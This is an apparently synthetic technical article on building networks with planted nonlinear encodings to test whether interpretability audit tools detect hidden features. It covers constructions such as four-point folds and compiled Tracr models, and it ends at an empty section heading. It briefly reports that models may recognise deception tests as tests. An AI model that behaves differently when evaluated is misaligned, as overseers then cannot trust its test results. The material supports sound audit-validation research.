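# Test models with planted nonlinear encodings for checking interpretability audit tools

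## What a planted encoding is, and how it tests an audit tool

Interpretability research studies what a neural network has learned by looking at the numbers inside it, not only its outputs. Much of the interest in it comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and considers whether understanding how models work makes them safer. An audit tool is any interpretability method used to find out whether a model holds a certain piece of information. For example, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained simple classifiers on the internals of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, to see whether the model distinguishes test prompts from real use. Their results suggest that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception tests as tests.

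An auditor can follow up a positive result, but a negative one is harder to interpret because the model may lack the information or may hold it in a form the tool cannot read. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result from a linear classifier weak evidence of absence, since it covers only linear readouts at one point in the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises the same concern about sparse autoencoders, where the layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or data may be wrong. With an ordinary model, an auditor cannot tell which explanation is correct, because there is no independent record of what the model stores.

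A planted encoding is a way of storing a variable in a network's activations that the builder chose or forced. The builder therefore knows the right answer, called the ground truth, before the tool runs. If the tool reports that the variable is absent, that counts as an error. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* is a public example. It uses a small text classifier in which, after a particular layer, seven of eight yes/no features each follow a single direction and the eighth does not.

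### The tools and their terms

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer of a network holds for a given input. A feature, as used here, is a property of the input, such as whether a text names a food. Barez and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally matters to it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat a feature as existing independently of any model. This looser sense suits a test better, because the test checks whether the network has a structure for the property.

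A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. Investigators usually fit the weights on labelled examples by logistic regression. A variant that takes less compute, difference-in-means, sets the weights to the average activation for inputs with the feature minus the average for inputs without it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes of that kind.

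AUC is the chance that a readout scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUC = Pr[s(positive) > s(negative)] + ½ Pr[s(positive) = s(negative)]

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect readout gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 is a signal with its sign reversed.

Steering means adding a fixed vector to the activations to change what the model does. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and is either off or on with some strength. In the standard version described by Barez and colleagues, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the summed strengths of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs neither a named feature nor labels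 for it. This difference follows the distinction in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) between looking for the components that match a given concept and breaking a network into components to find out what each one does.

A causal check edits a network's activations to test whether the network uses a code or merely contains it. In activation patching, the investigator copies all or part of an activation from one run of the network into another and records how the output changes. In a learned interchange intervention, the investigator makes the same kind of swap, but first trains a change of coordinates to find the part of the activation for which swapping changes the output exactly as changing a stated variable should.

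A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers train to show a chosen behaviour so that they can test tools on it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that how interpretable such a model is depends strongly on how researchers train it.

### Four points on a line

Suppose a layer holds one number x for each input, and x takes the values −3, −1, +1 and +3 equally often. Feature A is present when x is positive, and feature B is present when |x| is 1. Each occurs in half of the inputs, and the two are independent. An engineer could wire this encoding into a network by hand, because |x| is the sum of two units in the next layer, one computing max(x, 0) and the other max(−x, 0).

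| x | A | B | x² | x after steering by +2 | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | no | no | 9 | −1 | no | yes |
| −1 | no | yes | 1 | +1 | yes | yes |
| +1 | yes | yes | 1 | +3 | yes | no |
| +3 | yes | no | 9 | +5 | yes | no |

A linear probe reads A without error, but its AUC for B is always 0.5. Its score has the form wx + c. If w is positive, the two inputs that have B, at −1 and +1, each score higher than the input at −3 and lower than the input at +3, which both lack B. The inputs with B therefore score higher in two of the four pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.5. A negative w reverses all four comparisons and a w of zero makes them all ties, so the AUC is 0.5 in those cases too.

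The average of x is 0 whether or not B is present, so difference-in-means returns a zero vector, which gives no direction. Training a linear predictor doesn't help either. *LEACE* (2023), a work on removing concepts from activations, proves that no linear predictor beats a constant one under any convex loss if and only if the classes have the same mean. One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality, by which a linear predictor's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class mean. Replacing every input with its class mean therefore cannot raise the loss, and if the two means are equal, the inputs become identical and no predictor can do better than a constant. Logistic regression minimises a convex loss, so on these four points it ends with w = 0.

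Accuracy can easily make the layer seem to carry a faint linear trace of B. The rule "B is present when x exceeds −2" is right at −3, −1 and +1 and wrong at +3, so it scores 75%. It does so by correctly classifying one of the two sides where B is absent and misclassifying the other. This does not contradict the theorem, because the count of errors is not a convex loss. Accuracy is also unstable. A slight imbalance in the training sample tilts the fitted line, and accuracy on the four points can then be anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on the threshold, while the AUC stays at 0.5.

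*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal means do not guarantee an AUC of 0.5 for every linear score. For example, if a feature is present at x = 0 and absent at x = −1, −1 and +2, both means are 0, but x itself ranks the positive above two of the three negatives, an AUC of 0.67. A logistic probe fitted to its optimum on the same data still outputs a constant and scores exactly 0.5. In the four-point code, every linear score has an AUC of 0.5 because the points are symmetric and the means are equal.

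Squaring x separates the two cases completely, because x² is 1 wherever B is present and 9 wherever it is absent. The pattern also occurs outside constructed examples. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) reports an audit in which a linear adjustment changed the gap between two groups' mean scores from +0.250 to −0.007. A linear probe on the adjusted score then had an AUC of 0.44, or about 0.56 with the sign reversed, while a probe that could respond to separate intervals of the score reached 0.83.

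Splitting the inputs by A also exposes B, without a nonlinear probe. Among the inputs with A, B is present at +1 and absent at +3, so a linear score separates it perfectly. Among the inputs without A, B is present at −1 and absent at −3, and a linear score of the opposite sign does equally well. An exact decomposition of AUC by subgroup, given by He and colleagues, shows how these opposite signs cancel in the pooled data. When x is the score, the pair within A-absent contributes 1, the pair within A-present contributes 0, and the two mixed pairs contribute 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5. An auditor who happened to split the data by A would find a feature that a linear probe on the pooled data misses, but the difficulty is knowing which variable to split on.

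Steering fails in a different way. Adding 2 to x turns B on for the input at −3 and off for the input at +1. For the input at −1, it leaves B unchanged but flips A from absent to present. The input at +3 moves to +5, outside the normal range, where B stays absent if the network still determines B by distance from zero. B is present in two of the four cases both before and after the edit, so an investigator who reports only the average effect would conclude that the direction has nothing to do with B, even though the edit changed B for half of the inputs.

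### The forms a code can take

"Magnitude-coded" has two meanings, and confusing them makes linear tools look better or worse than they are. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the ordinary linear picture, in which each feature has its own direction and a strength along it, and the activation is the sum of strength times direction over all features. If a network stored the number of food words in a text as the length along a food direction, linear regression would recover the count, at least where other features do not interfere. This first kind of magnitude code poses no special difficulty. In the stricter sense, a feature is magnitude-coded if reading it depends on how far the activation lies from a reference point, or at what scale, rather than on which side it lies. B is a yes/no feature of this second kind. The distinction also applies to sparse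 autoencoders, which can reconstruct the four points with one latent for each side of zero, so that B shows only in how strongly a latent is active.

In a conjunctive code, a feature can be read only from a combination of two or more variables. The usual case is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. If P and Q are each +1 or −1 and lie on separate axes, their four combinations form the corners of a square, and the feature is present at two opposite corners. Every linear score again has an AUC of 0.5, but the product of the two coordinates identifies the feature perfectly.

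The four-point code is this square projected onto a line. Let P be the sign of x (±1), and let Q be +1 if x lies above the midpoint of its own half of the line and −1 if it lies below. The midpoints are −2 for the negative half and +2 for the positive half. Then x = 2P + Q, and B is present exactly when P and Q differ. B can therefore be described either as "close to zero" or as an XOR of the sign and the side of the midpoint. Measurements at the four points alone can't distinguish these descriptions, so graders of an audit exercise should expect both.

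The formula x = 2P + Q is also the smallest example of a code layered by scale. The coarse variable P changes x in steps of 2 and the fine variable Q changes it in steps of 1, so reading Q requires accounting for P first. More variables can share the axis at further scales, as in 4P + 2Q + R. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, have learned layered codes without anyone planting them.

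A builder can also encode a feature using a shape. A ring code puts two coordinates at a certain distance from a centre when the feature is present, and near the centre when it is absent. A shell code does the same in more dimensions. In both codes, the sum of the squared distances from the centre along each coordinate shows whether the feature is present. In one dimension, a shell is a pair of points, and the four-point code is two such pairs, one inside the other.

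*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) uses symmetry to determine how far beyond linear a family of probes should go. A network's internal coordinates are partly arbitrary, so rescaling, mixing or shifting them should not change the family. The paper proves that the only nonzero families with a finite number of free coefficients that meet this requirement are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 covers the four-point code, XOR, the ring and the shell. The family needs the lower-degree terms to handle shifts. If the four points move by 10, to 7, 9, 11 and 13, a threshold on x² no longer works, but one on (x − 10)², which includes a linear term, does.

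A full degree-2 probe grows quickly with the size of the activation, from 2,145 coefficients for 64 numbers to about 8.4 million for 4,096. Lee and Kondor therefore test a smaller version built on a single product of two weighted sums. It beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUC on a task about agreement between words, across several sizes of the Pythia language models. Degree 2 is not always enough, though. The finest variable in 4P + 2Q + R switches seven times along the axis, so only a polynomial of degree 7 or more can represent it.

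### Linear representation and linear readability

Garg and colleagues distinguish between "linearly represented" and "linearly readable", which researchers often use interchangeably. A set of features has a linear representation when the activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, with the feature values as weights. A feature is linearly readable (their word is "accessible") when some weighted sum of the activation's entries equals its value to within a small error. Linear representation constrains how the network encodes features, and it supports steering. A linear probe tests readability, which constrains how the next layer or an outside observer can decode a feature.

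A variable can have a linear representation even when no threshold on x separates its values. Q is an example. Since x = 2P + Q, changing Q from −1 to +1 adds 2 to x whatever P is, so Q has a linear representation. But Q is +1 when x is −1 or +3, and −1 when x is −3 or +1, so no threshold separates the two values, and the best linear score has an AUC of 0.75. B is neither linearly represented nor separable by a threshold. Turning B on adds 2 to x when A is absent and subtracts 2 when A is present, so no fixed vector represents it. Elhage and colleagues remark that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. This code illustrates their point, since it is linear in P and Q but nonlinear in A and B.

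For larger networks, Garg and colleagues bound the number of neurons a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. If the reader may use any method, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough. If the reader must be linear, the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), and order k² log m suffices. The requirement rises from roughly proportional to k to roughly proportional to k². The increase comes from interference, in which a linear probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose vector is not at right angles to the probe.

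A linear probe can also succeed when a representation is mostly curved. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two known variables through a fixed random transformation into a small network and compared an untrained version with a trained one. At a width of about 100 units, a linear probe recovered the two variables almost perfectly from both versions. But the variables accounted linearly for only about 20% of the variation in the untrained network's activations, against 99% in a wide network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). A test of whether a linear probe can miss a feature must therefore plant one that is not linearly readable, and a curved encoding does not guarantee that.

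### What a fair test must establish

A planted encoding lets us count an audit tool's errors only if the planting succeeded. Four conditions must hold, and each can fail independently.

The feature has to be present in the activations under audit, and the best evidence of this is often the network's own output. *LEACE* invokes the data processing inequality, by which an output can hold no more information about a concept than the hidden state that produced it. If the later layers receive only the audited activation and the output still identifies the feature correctly, that activation must contain the information. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, later layers may also get the information from other token positions. The argument then holds only for the activations at all positions taken together.

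The other route is a nonlinear probe, but a flexible probe may succeed because it computes the feature itself, not because the network has done so. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on a control task that it can learn only through its own capacity, and trusting it more the further its accuracy on the real task exceeds its accuracy on the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this penalises probes for being good at memorising, and that simple probes are more likely to misjudge what a model has learned. This dispute matters less for a planted code, because the builder can write down the short formula that should work, such as x², and test it directly.

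The network also has to use the code. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations in activations, not causal variables. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) separates three claims that people tend to confuse: a feature may predict sentiment, help steer sentiment, or mediate the model's own decision about sentiment, and each claim needs its own test. The same caution applies to a tool that recovers the planted direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that the usual recovery score for sparse autoencoders measures the angle between a known direction and the nearest dictionary entry, while a different part of the autoencoder determines whether that entry ever activates.

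A causal check for B has to change B without changing A. Suppose the investigator takes an input at −3, which has neither feature, and patches in the x of an input at +1, which has both. The output should now indicate both features. This shows that the network uses x, but it doesn't isolate B, because x is a single number and a linear swap replaces all of it or none of it. The investigator instead has to swap |x| and keep the sign, which moves the input from −3 to −1. If the output then indicates B but not A, the network treats distance from zero as a separate variable. A causal check restricted to linear parts of the activation would fail here and wrongly suggest that the network does not use B on its own.

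The layer must not contain a linear copy of B beside the planted code. Suppose it held a second number y, equal to 0.1 when B is present and 0 otherwise. The four points on the x axis would look as before, but a linear probe would read B perfectly from y, and its success would not show that it can read folded codes. Such copies seem easy to leave behind by accident, because nothing in training pushes the network to remove a convenient one. The builder can check that the class means coincide across the whole activation, and can erase any remaining difference with the formula in *LEACE*, which removes the linear trace while changing the activations as little as possible. On the data used to fit the eraser, as He and colleagues note, a linear probe scores at chance by construction, so the check needs fresh data. If the network was relying on the copy, erasing it changes the network's behaviour,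 so the builder then has to check again that the network uses the planted code.

Finally, the tool should not be given the shape of the code in advance, although a supervised probe does need the feature's name and labelled examples. If an investigator plots the activations, sees the fold and then chooses x², the result shows that the feature is readable, but not that the method would have found it on an unfamiliar model. The investigator should therefore fix the layer and the family of probes beforehand. The set of test models should also include some with no planted feature, so that a tool gains no advantage by always answering "present".

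A tool can also answer correctly without using the activations. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that standard tests for verbalisation tools, which put a model's activations into words, can be solved without access to the internals of the model under study. A score on such a test may measure how well the tool guesses from the prompt. For a planted feature that is visible in the text, such as a mention of food, the obvious comparison is a tool that reads only the text.

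## Compiled transformers with known variables

Someone who writes a network's weights by hand, rather than training it, knows what every number inside it stands for. This is practical for something as small as the four-point code but tedious for almost anything larger. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) automated the job with a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. They proposed compiled models partly as test cases for interpretability tools, including classifier probes.

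### From a program to weights

In a transformer, each token of the input (here, each letter) has its own activation, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in turn. Attention layers move information between positions by averaging over some of them. MLP layers, which are small networks of units such as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), compute something new at each position separately. RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has operations that match both kinds of layer. Elementwise operations match MLP layers and work on each position alone. Select and aggregate operations together match attention layers. Select marks a set of positions for each position, and aggregate averages a variable over the marked positions.

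The main example in *Tracr* computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", is_x takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1 and frac_prevs takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It traces the program and builds a graph of the operations, from the letters and their positions at one end to frac_prevs at the other.
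2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The list is always finite because the vocabulary and the input length are finite, though it may include values that never occur.
3. It translates each operation separately. The comparison with "x" becomes an MLP block and the averaging becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that nothing runs before its inputs exist. Here is_x goes into the first MLP layer and frac_prevs into the second attention layer. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing, and exist only because the two kinds of layer must alternate.
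5. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and stacks the blocks into a model.
6. It converts this description into ordinary weight matrices.

Tracr encodes each variable as either categorical or numerical. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest (a one-hot code). A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds its value. The letters and positions are categorical, while is_x and frac_prevs are numerical. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, including a marker for the start of the sequence and a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

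### Why linear tools have an easy time

An auditor can find is_x in the activations after the first MLP layer using a linear probe with a weight of 1 on one dimension and a threshold of 0.5. No other variable interferes, because none has any component along that dimension. The same probe works in every later layer, since Tracr reserves a variable's dimensions for the whole depth of the network even if only one operation uses them. A linear probe can also pick out any single value of a categorical variable, such as a letter or position, because each value has its own direction.

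The numerical variables are magnitude codes, but harmless ones. Linear regression recovers frac_prevs exactly, and a threshold can test whether it exceeds one half. A single threshold can't test whether it equals one half, because other values, such as 1/3 and 1, lie on both sides, but the program doesn't depend on that test.

The effect of steering is just as predictable. If an investigator adds 1 to is_x at the letter "a" in "xacx" before the averaging, the output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4.

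Even this small model contains a redundant copy of is_x. The input dimension for the letter "x", labelled tokens:x, is 1 exactly where is_x is 1. A probe can read the variable perfectly from tokens:x after the first MLP layer, but editing tokens:x there has no effect on the output because the averaging head reads only is_x. A sparse autoencoder might not separate the two dimensions. If its dictionary directions have unit length, two separate latents of strength 1 add 2 to the sparsity penalty, while one latent pointing halfway between the dimensions reconstructs both and adds only √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the merged latent, whose cosine similarity with the true is_x direction is 0.71. An auditor who scored the autoencoder on recovering each program variable separately would lower its score for a reasonable decomposition.

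Other simplifications help linear tools. Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, the step with which ordinary transformers rescale each activation before a layer reads it, so a magnitude written by one layer reaches the next unchanged. The queries and keys, which determine the positions an attention head attends to, have to be categorical and are therefore one-hot, although the variable that the head averages may be numerical. Each variable also lies along individual coordinates, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this lets someone interpret the model just by inspecting its activations. They suggest rotating the coordinates when a test needs some obfuscation. That would stop a person from reading the values off a chart, but it wouldn't affect a linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate to match.

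### What compression changes

Trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to induce it by compressing the residual stream from D dimensions to d with a D × d matrix W. The compressed model applies W whenever a layer writes to the stream and the transpose of W whenever a layer reads from it. Gradient descent trains only W, for 300,000 steps, to match the uncompressed model's final output and the output of every layer. Training took between one and four hours on two CPU cores.

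The "x"-counting model performed essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and worse with fewer than 6. In a version with 8 dimensions, tokens:x, is_x and frac_prevs mostly had dimensions to themselves, with some overlap between tokens:x and is_x, which carry nearly the same information. The dimensions for the irrelevant letters "a", "b" and "c" had disappeared, and those for the positions overlapped. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation whether or not the task needs them, did not keep the same features.

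The compressed model is a harder target, but its encoding remains linear. If h is the row of original numbers, the compressed activation is hW, so each original dimension contributes its value times a fixed row of W. A given change to one variable still adds the same vector, whatever the other variables' values. A linear readout with weights u gives hWu, the same as a readout with weights Wu on the original activation, so a linear probe could already read before compression anything it can read afterward. Compression can remove linear readability by making the rows of W overlap, but it can't make one variable reverse another's effect.

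When two independent yes/no variables a and b are projected onto a single axis as αa + βb, the average position of inputs with b is β higher than that of inputs without it. By the equal-means theorem from *LEACE*, a linear predictor of b therefore does better than a constant unless β is zero, in which case the axis holds no information about b. This projection can't produce the four-point code, which needs a term that depends on a and b together.

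Mutually exclusive values, however, may have lost their separate directions in the second compression experiment. The program sorts distinct numbers by first computing each number's target position. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original model's stayed around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues attribute the difference to the target position, which the original stores as a one-hot code and the compressed model seems to store as a number on one dimension. If they are right, "this number belongs in the middle" is now a point between two extremes instead of its own direction, and with an odd number of equally common positions, a linear score for it has an AUC of 0.5. They describe this unplanned change as a setback, because the compiler's labels no longer give the exact ground truth, but also as an opportunity to study how networks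 naturally represent such values.

### A folded variable wired by hand

Since linear compression can't fold one independent variable over another, the builder has to add the fold. The construction below is a worked example and comes from none of the cited papers. Take two binary variables a and b, and compute

v = 6a + 2b − 3 − 4 ReLU(a + b − 1).

The last term is active only when both variables are 1, so it equals −4ab. The whole expression factors into (2a − 1)(3 − 2b), in which a sets the sign of v and b sets its size. A later layer recovers b with

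b = (3 − ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v)) / 2.

| a | b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | v | ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v) | decoded b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

The decoder is right in all four cases. Two more units compute (ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1)) / 2, which gives *a* as 0 or 1.

The planted encoding described so far would fail as a test, because a linear probe would read b from its old dimension. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream without replacing what is there, so the dimensions that held a and b still hold them after the layer has written v. A Tracr program could compute v, since RASP permits any elementwise function. But Tracr would keep the dimensions for a and b reserved until the last layer, so the builder has to edit the compiled weights.

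One MLP layer with four hidden units can write v and erase a and b. The units compute ReLU(a), ReLU(b), ReLU(a + b − 1) and the constant 1. Since a and b are binary, ReLU(a) = a and ReLU(b) = b. The layer adds 6a + 2b − 4 ReLU(a + b − 1) − 3 to the dimension for v. It also subtracts a and b from their own dimensions, which leaves both at zero. The audit should use the residual stream after this layer rather than the layer's hidden units, because one of those units is b itself.

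Clearing those two dimensions may still not be enough. If b is Tracr's is_x, the letter embedding contains the same information in tokens:x, and the builder has to erase that as well. The builder also has to erase partial traces of b. If a and b are erased but their product ab stays in the stream for a later operation, a linear score for b still reaches an AUC of 0.75, because ab is sometimes 1 when b is present and always 0 when it is absent. A compiled model with four letters and four positions has only 256 possible inputs, so the builder can list every activation and compare the class averages exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

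The inputs also need to be balanced so that a is 1 in half of them. Let p be the share of inputs in which a is 1, independently of b. The average of v is 3(2p − 1) without b and 2p − 1 with it, and these agree only when p is one half. For any other p, ranking the inputs by −v gives an AUC of p for b, and ranking them by v gives 1 − p, however common b is. For example, if a means "this letter is x" and the test draws letters evenly from a, b, c and x, then p is 0.25 and a linear probe reaches an AUC of 0.75 even without any leftover copy.

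Adding normalisation to the model would create another leak. Many current language models divide each activation by its root mean square before passing it to a layer. Take an activation with two entries, v and the constant 1. Its root mean square is 1 when v is ±1 and √5 when v is ±3. After the division, the constant entry is 1 where b is present and about 0.45 where b is absent, so a linear probe can recover b from it perfectly. A fold that hides b from linear probes in the raw residual stream can therefore fail to hide it after normalisation, so the builder should state exactly where the auditor may read activations.

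Attention limits how the rest of the network can use v. Because v is numerical, Tracr's heads can't use it as a query or key until an MLP layer has decoded it. A head can copy v intact from a single position, but averaging v over several positions mixes their codes. For example, the codes −3 and +3 average to 0, which the decoder turns into 1.5.

### Later compilers and trained benchmarks

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer compiler that removes some of the manual work. In its language, the MLP layers follow explicit rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set that variable to this". The rules can overwrite a variable, so a program could reset a and b once it had computed v. ALTA also allows loops, and it needs units only for the rules a program contains, whereas Tracr builds lookup tables over all combinations of values. For example, checking whether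 a string of N symbols, each with K possible values, belongs to a list of V strings takes K^N hidden dimensions with a naive table and V with rules. A compiled program for SCAN, a benchmark of translating commands into actions, has more than 10^60 possible combinations of variable values but fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions in its MLP. Like Tracr, ALTA leaves out layer normalisation and stores categorical variables as one-hot codes. Shaw and colleagues mention test cases for interpretability tools only as a possible future use.

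The compiled programs for parity, which determine whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, show the difference between computing a variable nonlinearly and encoding it nonlinearly. One program reads the sequence one symbol at a time and flips a stored bit at each 1. Parity is an XOR of all the inputs, so no linear probe can read it from them, but once the program has computed the bit, the compiler stores it one-hot and a linear probe can read it easily. In another program, an attention head counts the ones and the next MLP layer takes the remainder after division by 2. Between those two layers, parity is available only through the count, and it alternates each time the count increases by one. For random sequences of two or more symbols, the average count is the same whether parity is odd or even, so a linear predictor fails. It's debatable whether that failure is a mistake, because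 the network hasn't computed parity yet. The hand-wired plant avoids this ambiguity because b exists as a variable before the fold.

Shaw and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on parity. These models handled sequences somewhat longer than those in training, but not sequences with more 1s. This matches the behavior of the counting program rather than the step-by-step one. Compiling a program shows that some set of weights can implement it, but training may well produce weights that implement a different program.

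In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train models to a known design because compiled weights differ from trained ones. They object that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero and that nothing in it is in superposition. They also find linear compression inadequate, because it leaves the model's structure unchanged, including components that are entirely zero. Their benchmark contains 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr circuits. During training, they patch activations between inputs, make the matching swap in the Tracr model, and penalise any difference between the two outputs. They also penalise the model when a swap outside the intended circuit changes its answer. They found that without this second penalty, models reached the right outputs partly through components outside the circuit.

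InterpBench fixes which attention head or MLP layer carries a variable, but training determines how the activations inside that component encode it. That suits tools that look for circuits (the components and connections that carry out a task), but it doesn't supply a known encoding for a probe to find. Gupta and colleagues suggest training at the level of subspaces as future work, which would come closer to supplying one. They left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because the models are so small and have so few true features that the results would mean little.

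Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, trained several circuits to share one MLP layer so that single neurons might respond to unrelated things. They did not check whether the neurons do, or run a sparse autoencoder on the models.

Sparse autoencoders have been tested on Tracr models at least once, in a narrow experiment. In an appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), O'Neill and Bui compiled one program that reverses a list, one that counts a token's share of the previous positions, and two that sort. A compiled model always performs its one task, so they made negative examples by corrupting activations directly. They added noise to the attention vectors whose weight matrices were all zero and set the others to zero. They scored each attention component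 by how many latents were strongest on the intact examples and never on the corrupted ones. The method separated working from idle components with an AUC of 1.0 on all four tasks. O'Neill and Bui say good results were to be expected on such a simple task. The autoencoder detected a difference that the corruption had introduced, and the experiment doesn't show whether any latent corresponds to a variable like is_x.

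*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests recovery more directly. It uses a trained model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few fixed vectors, one for each active neuron, so the true vectors are known. The paper compares a sparse autoencoder, trained to rebuild the output, with a transcoder, a similar dictionary trained to predict the layer's output from its input. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower, and the average similarity between the true vectors and the nearest dictionary entries was 52.6% higher. This suggests that using a layer's input helps a tool find the true vectors. But both tools assume that the output is a sum of fixed vectors, so the test does not cover folds.

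### A puzzle with every weight on view

A network can also be hard to audit when its weights are public. Jane Street, a trading firm, published the weights of a hand-designed network as a puzzle and asked solvers to work out what it does. The network returns 0 for almost every input. One solver, a student named Alex, realized that it had not been trained because all its weights are integers.

The last layers test whether 16 numbers match 16 stored targets. For a number n and a target t, they compute

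ReLU(n − t − 1) − 2 ReLU(n − t) + ReLU(n − t + 1),

which is 1 when n equals t and 0 for every other integer. This is a magnitude code in the strict sense. A linear readout of n can't detect a match with a target in the middle of the range, but a linear readout of the three ReLU units can.

Alex understood this part quickly and then spent days on the rest. He cut the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 by merging redundant units, but automatic solvers still made no progress. He then noticed that the layer widths repeat 32 times and guessed that the network computes a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is very hard to reverse. He compared the network's activations with the outputs of common hash functions and found that MD5 matched. The answer was a pair of English words whose hash equals the stored target, and he found it by trying words from a large enough list.

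Probes would have been little help in finding the match, because training one requires examples of the feature, and the only known way to get an example was to solve the puzzle. Alex also found that the network computes the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters, and Jane Street told him that the bug was unintentional. The builder's description of a network can therefore be wrong even when the weights are hand-written, so it needs checking against the network itself.

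### How high the bar is

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating evaluations on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Compiled models are simpler than trained ones and fit existing ideas about transformers unusually well, so a tool may succeed by exploiting these properties. If anything, the advice is too generous for linear probes, because is_x has its own reserved dimension and recovering it from there shows little more than that the probe's code runs.

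A method's failure on these models is harder to interpret than the phrase "minimum bar" implies. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find the circuits in their models won't give faithful results on the largest language models, but their own results give reason to doubt this. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and observes the effect, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what to remove by following gradients (p ≈ 0.0004). Edge attribution patching, a simple gradient-based method, also did poorly. The models turned out to have very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until they passed every swap test. A version of the method that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC. Some of the failures may therefore come from how the researchers made the models. Lindner and colleagues allow for this, noting that a method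 might rely on features that real models have and compiled ones lack.

The folded plant makes the encoding harder to detect but leaves everything else easy. A linear probe is certain to fail on it, so running one only confirms that the planting worked. The test is informative only for tools that claim to find more than directions, and even for those it is weak in its basic form, because a plot of v shows four clusters. Rotating the coordinates and adding unrelated variables would hide the clusters from casual inspection without helping a linear probe, as long as the added variables are independent of b. Compression would hide them further, but the spacing between values of v limits how much can be used. Neighbouring values are 2 apart, so once interference from other variables shifts v by more than 1, the network's own decoder starts to confuse the presence of b with its absence.

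## A public puzzle: one nonlinear feature among eight

A small trained network that anyone can audit contains a fold much like the hand-wired one. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published it in 2026 as Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1. Solvers knew from the start that seven of the network's eight features are linear after a particular layer and that one is not. They had to find the nonlinear feature, explain its geometry, and train their own model with a more unusual encoding. Some built rings and shells. BlueDot paid prizes of $250 to $1,000 and lists about 150 correct submissions. Several solvers published their independent analyses of the layer.

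### The network

A public sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns a short text into 384 numbers. The encoder is frozen: its weights stay fixed while the rest of the network trains. A five-layer MLP turns the 384 numbers into eight separate probabilities, one for each yes/no feature: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. A text can have more than one feature. For example, "Should I eat pizza?" is a question and mentions food. The network gets each feature right more than 95% of the time.

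The write-ups number the layers differently. Most call the layer in question hidden 2 or the second layer, while *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a*, a write-up of one prizewinning entry, also calls it the output of the third ReLU. The two labels agree if the count starts at zero, with the text passing through hidden 0, 1, 2 and 3 before the output layer. The puzzle concerns the 64 numbers at hidden 2 after the ReLU.

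### From a linear probe to a quadratic one

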